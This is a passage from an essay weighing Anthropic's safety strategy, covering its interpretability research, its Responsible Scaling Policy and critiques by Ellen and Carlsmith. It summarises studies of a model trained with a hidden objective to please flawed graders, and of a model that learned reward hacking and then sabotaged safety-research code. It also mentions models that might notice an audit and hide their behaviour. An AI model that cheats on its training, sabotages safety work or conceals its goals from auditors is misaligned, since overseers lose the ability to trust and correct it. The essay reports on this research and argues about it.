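Supporters hoped Anthropic would use large models to learn things about safety that researchers could not learn from small ones. Its first interpretability paper, in December 2021, explained toy models with one or two layers. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product.

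Anthropic researchers built a simplified stand-in for a language model out of parts that people could interpret, and used it to trace the steps between a question and an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model identify Texas and then Austin. To check that the first step mattered, they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model chose a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it.

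The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations covered only part of the computation, and working through a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The researchers could not reliably save time by asking the model to explain itself. When they asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, but they found a different procedure inside the network.

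Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that researchers would find patterns like these and still not know whether a system was plotting against them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an experiment close to that problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, also in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high marks from the automated graders used in AI training, even where the graders were wrong. One supposed error was that the graders scored recipes higher for including chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

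This is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real audit would be. The researchers had planted the objective, so there was something definite to find, and the training data contained documents about the graders' errors. Nobody would write such documents for a goal a model developed by accident. A more capable system might also realise that people were auditing it and change its behaviour.

Anthropic has also shown how a bad goal could arise by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. When they asked it to help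 with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some of the longer tasks it carried out by itself.

Oddly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. Anthropic said it had started using the method on Claude. This work is close to what the founders had promised, since the researchers found a problem in a realistic training process, worked out a partial fix and published both. A group with access only to small models would have struggled to do the same, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can cheat in these ways.

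Yudkowsky's forecast of "far too little done far too late" has not been settled, but these results show more progress than a reader of his 2021 remarks might have expected. The "too late" part of the forecast looks stronger than the "too little" part. Lindsey's team could explain a quarter of a set of short prompts on a model that was small even then, and Anthropic has since roughly doubled the speed at which it improves its models. There seems to be no comparable measurement of the pace of interpretability research, which would have to speed up just as much to avoid falling further behind.

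### A policy that other labs adopted

The best-documented case of Anthropic's influence is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Before the AI Safety Summit that autumn, the British government asked leading developers to set out policies of this kind. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The order of events fits the hope that other labs would copy Anthropic, but several others were also encouraging labs to act. METR, then part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had helped develop the idea, and Christiano promoted it himself. He had also recently joined the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, so his advocacy is hard to classify as influence from inside or outside the company. The British request might have produced similar documents without any example to copy. To show that OpenAI or DeepMind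 acted because of Anthropic, one would need their internal records about why they acted when they did.

It is also unclear how much good the copying did. Christiano thought such policies reduced risk and made regulation more likely, but he did not consider them a substitute for it. Critics on LessWrong thought they were weaker than the risk management that other industries already used. Anthropic has since loosened its own version. In 2023 it promised that before it reached the next safety level, it would define the one after that. It had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Rivals could have learned from Anthropic to revise a safety policy when it became inconvenient, as well as to publish one.

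Anthropic now seems to expect less from leading by example alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

### Ellen's case and an early employee's reply

Remmelt Ellen made the most sweeping case against the founders in September 2025, in the LessWrong post whose list of investors Tallinn corrected. Ellen argued that Amodei and his circle had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He said they had scaled GPT at OpenAI, then founded a company that competed on capabilities, and had given sincere but faulty safety reasons for both. He thought each of these two steps had brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did later could make up for it. He acknowledged that the post was one-sided and left out good things Anthropic's staff had done.

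Much of Ellen's evidence comes from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei insisted on GPT-3's huge scale although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Ellen used Hao's reporting to argue against the premise that others would have built large models anyway. After GPT-3, Google's head of research urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

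That is a guess, and DeepMind had begun its own large language model in 2020, although a former OpenAI researcher helped to start it. GPT-3 was also finished before anyone had to decide whether to support Anthropic, so refusing in 2021 could not have undone it. GPT-3 was a warning about how the founders might behave, but by then investors and recruits could prevent only the harm from the new company.

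Ellen's evidence on this point was weaker when he wrote. He cited Claude's ability to read long texts, its skill at programming and an early agent that could operate a computer, but acknowledged that none was a major advance on other models. He wrote that one could argue Anthropic had kept to its original commitments. His case became stronger fourteen months later, when Anthropic topped Epoch's index and told investors that it was counting on AI to speed up its research.

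His dismissal of Anthropic's safety research is less persuasive. He believes people can never control general AI well enough to stay safe, and if that is true, no experiment on Claude could count in the company's favour. Readers who think the problem is hard but solvable have no reason to give the auditing results so little weight.

Another of Ellen's predictions has fared badly. He suggested, without much confidence, that Anthropic campaigned about risks it could address with little sacrifice and avoided subjects that would require more, such as surveillance by the American government. Whatever its motives, Anthropic has since taken a position on surveillance that hurt it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated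 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court that autumn.

An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 answered Ellen in the comments. The employee had thought then, and still thought, that the company was "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity". The employee disputed Hao's reliability and many of Ellen's factual claims, and said the two also disagreed about more basic things, such as whether Anthropic had published any important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had no time for a detailed rebuttal and said some of the relevant information was not public.

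The reply is mostly useful as testimony from an employee who had worked at the company for four years, had written down in advance what would make them quit, and had not quit. They gave two examples of what would make them leave. One was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it, and the other was the abolition of the company's trust without a good replacement. They had also decided beforehand not to count their pay or their pledged donations as a reason to stay.

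Other users asked how much these lines could rule out. One thought that the public and some staff had already been left with a convenient misunderstanding of the policy, and that the trust had little practical influence over who joined the board. Another, writing about the policy's third version, said it was hard to see what would ever count as a violation if Anthropic could change the policy through the proper steps whenever it became too expensive. This is a strong objection, because a personal promise to leave if the company breaks its rules does not restrain a company that can rewrite them.

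### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith accepted a large part of the critics' case and joined Anthropic anyway. When he left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, he wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the company itself might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, because he expected the useful things that only a frontier company can do well, such as sharing evidence of danger and setting an example in how to test for it, to outweigh what the company added to the race.

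He had spent much of that year writing up the most promising plan for building superintelligence safely, and working through the details had made him more pessimistic. He described the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. People would find it harder and harder to check the work of those systems, which might be trying to undermine them.

METR's findings a year later suggest that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, as the plan requires. But METR's best evidence is about tasks with clear answers, and determining whether a powerful model has safe goals is not such a task. If AI helps more with capabilities than with safety, the gap that Carlsmith worried about will widen.

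He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or open safety research, and he wished he were more confident that it would. One reader asked whether investors wouldn't just replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. The share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing would make that difficult for outside shareholders, because the trust chooses a majority of the directors and the founders control most of the other votes. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust. The decision to stop would therefore rest largely with the founders, who have less excuse than most executives to blame shareholders if they carry on.

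### Outcomes that both sides can claim

Critics can point to Anthropic's revenue and its place on Epoch's index as proof that it joined the race. Supporters can say that if it had stayed small, it would have had no frontier models to study and nobody would have cared about its safety policy. Both sides agree that Anthropic has succeeded, but they disagree about whether OpenAI and Google would be moving more slowly without it, and their arguments about that have mostly been guesses.

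Both sides can also cite the cheating experiment. It supports the argument for studying realistic models, because the researchers found a danger that might otherwise have surprised them, but it also supports not building such models yet, because the danger came from an ordinary commercial training process and the fix did not stop the cheating itself.

METR's assessment divides people in a similar way. On one side, a company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to let outside researchers study its internal data for eleven weeks and publish an unwelcome conclusion. On the other, the researchers concluded that Anthropic is speeding up, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence others could see.
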